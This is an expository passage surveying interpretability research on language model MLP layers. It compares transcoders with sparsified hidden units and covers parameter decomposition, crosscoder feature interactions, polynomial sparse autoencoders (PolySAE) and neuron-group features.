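In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question the assumption behind transcoders, that the original hidden units are too mixed to use. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for learned features that read and write almost the same directions as a single hidden unit, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these made up 5.9% of the learned features for the smallest model and 37.1% for the largest. Because they are active far more often than other features, they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all activations, respectively. They were much rarer in early layers.

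The remaining learned features are less reliable. They mostly failed to match the block's slopes, and few of them reappeared in another transcoder trained from a different random start. With 32,000 learned features, about 94% of those that matched a unit reappeared, but only about 9% of the rest did. With a million learned features, the figures were about 91% and 1%. Features that didn't match a unit still made up about half of all those that reappeared, because there were so many of them.

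Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from only the most active hidden units. Without modification, these units performed much worse than transcoders, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. But with a single trained linear correction to the block's output, they matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on predictions.

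The hidden units are still polysemantic over their full range of activity, and only their strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder features. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, the selected transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while hidden units almost never did.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoids the replacement problem by splitting the model's own weight matrices into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. The pieces and a remainder term add up to the original weights. The method trains the pieces so that only a few matter on any input, and tests this by removing the others in the most damaging combinations. On a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active pieces than either kind of transcoder. The model keeps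 its original nonlinearities, so pieces that lead into the same hidden unit can still interact there.

### Learned features that meet in one unit

Even good learned features have to pass through shared hidden units. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much they meet there. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one set of learned features. For each token and hidden unit, the paper finds the learned feature i that contributes most to the unit's input. The interaction of another learned feature j with i is then, apart from a constant,

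‖oₖ‖ · |uⱼmⱼₖ|

where uⱼ is the activation of j, mⱼₖ is its weight into unit k, and ‖oₖ‖ is the size of the unit's output weights. The formula comes from a bound on the error of treating each unit as if only its largest contributor reached it.

In a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, the largest contributor supplied 30% of the total on average. Penalizing the other contributions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, or to 80% with about 20% higher reconstruction loss. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the largest contributor at each unit in the middle layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's benefit to the model's predictions, compared with 10% without a penalty. A stronger penalty halved the benefit of the full reconstruction. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction was similar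 in the larger Pythia models.

The penalty changed the crosscoder but not the language model's hidden units, so the same units can look heavily mixed or nearly separate depending on which learned features describe their inputs.

The measure also counts additive mixing. If a ReLU unit is always on, its inputs just add up, but the formula still gives them a positive interaction. As a check, the paper repeated the removals with the Shapley–Taylor index, which compares outputs, and got similar results. It also sorted the 1,536 learned features into 73 clusters by interaction strength. Given descriptions of some members of a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member out of five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

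### Products of learned features

An ordinary sparse autoencoder adds up the directions of its active learned features, so it has no term for what two of them mean together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of pairs and triples:

x̂ = c + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z ⊗ z lists every product zᵢzⱼ, and B assigns a direction to each. In the standard example, the product of a learned feature for "star" and one for "coffee" contributes to representing "Starbucks". 16,384 learned features form about 134 million pairs, too many to fit separately, so all the pairs share a small number (such as 64) of products of weighted sums.

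They tested this on GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B, with three kinds of autoencoder for each. They measured how well a single learned feature could classify texts, for example by topic or programming language. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 8 percentage points, but by only about 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. Reconstruction error stayed about the same.

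The evidence about the interactions themselves is weaker. In GPT-2 Small, the learned strength of a pair had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features occurred together, so the product terms don't just count co-occurrences, but that doesn't make them meaningful. GPT-4o-mini gave 12% of 70,000 pairs a score above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts, and PolySAE did better than an ordinary autoencoder on 21. But they steered by adding the two single-feature directions, without the product term, so this tests PolySAE's learned directions and not its interactions.

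The product terms also describe how a layer represents a combination, which may not be how a block computed it. An ordinary autoencoder can instead learn a separate feature for "Starbucks". The reconstruction errors are too similar to show which description is closer to what the model does.

### Groups of units as learned features

Another option is to build learned features out of the hidden units themselves. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, collect a block's activations for many tokens in a table A and approximate it as

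A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a sparse combination of hidden units, and Y gives the strength of each combination on each token. The strengths can't be negative, so the combinations can only add to one another. CODEC groups units by their contributions to an output, whereas this method uses only their activations.

Shafran and colleagues tested groups from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They had a language model describe each group's concept from the texts that activated the group most, then write new sentences with and without that concept. More than 75% of the groups matched the sentences with the concept more closely than those without it, a result about as good as that of public sparse autoencoders. In Llama and Gemma, they also amplified each group while the model continued the words "I think that". Judged on both concept and fluency, the groups steered the text better than the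 autoencoders' learned features in every layer tested. The groups often equalled or beat directions computed from labelled examples.

The groups for the days of the week shared a core of hidden units. Amplifying that core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores (logits) of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the units exclusive to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. A core unit therefore serves seven learned features, but these features are closely related, unlike the arbitrary pairs that share a unit in the Boolean networks of Adler and colleagues.

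These experiments used at most 400 groups per layer. It is unknown whether the method still works with the thousands of learned features a sparse autoencoder can supply.
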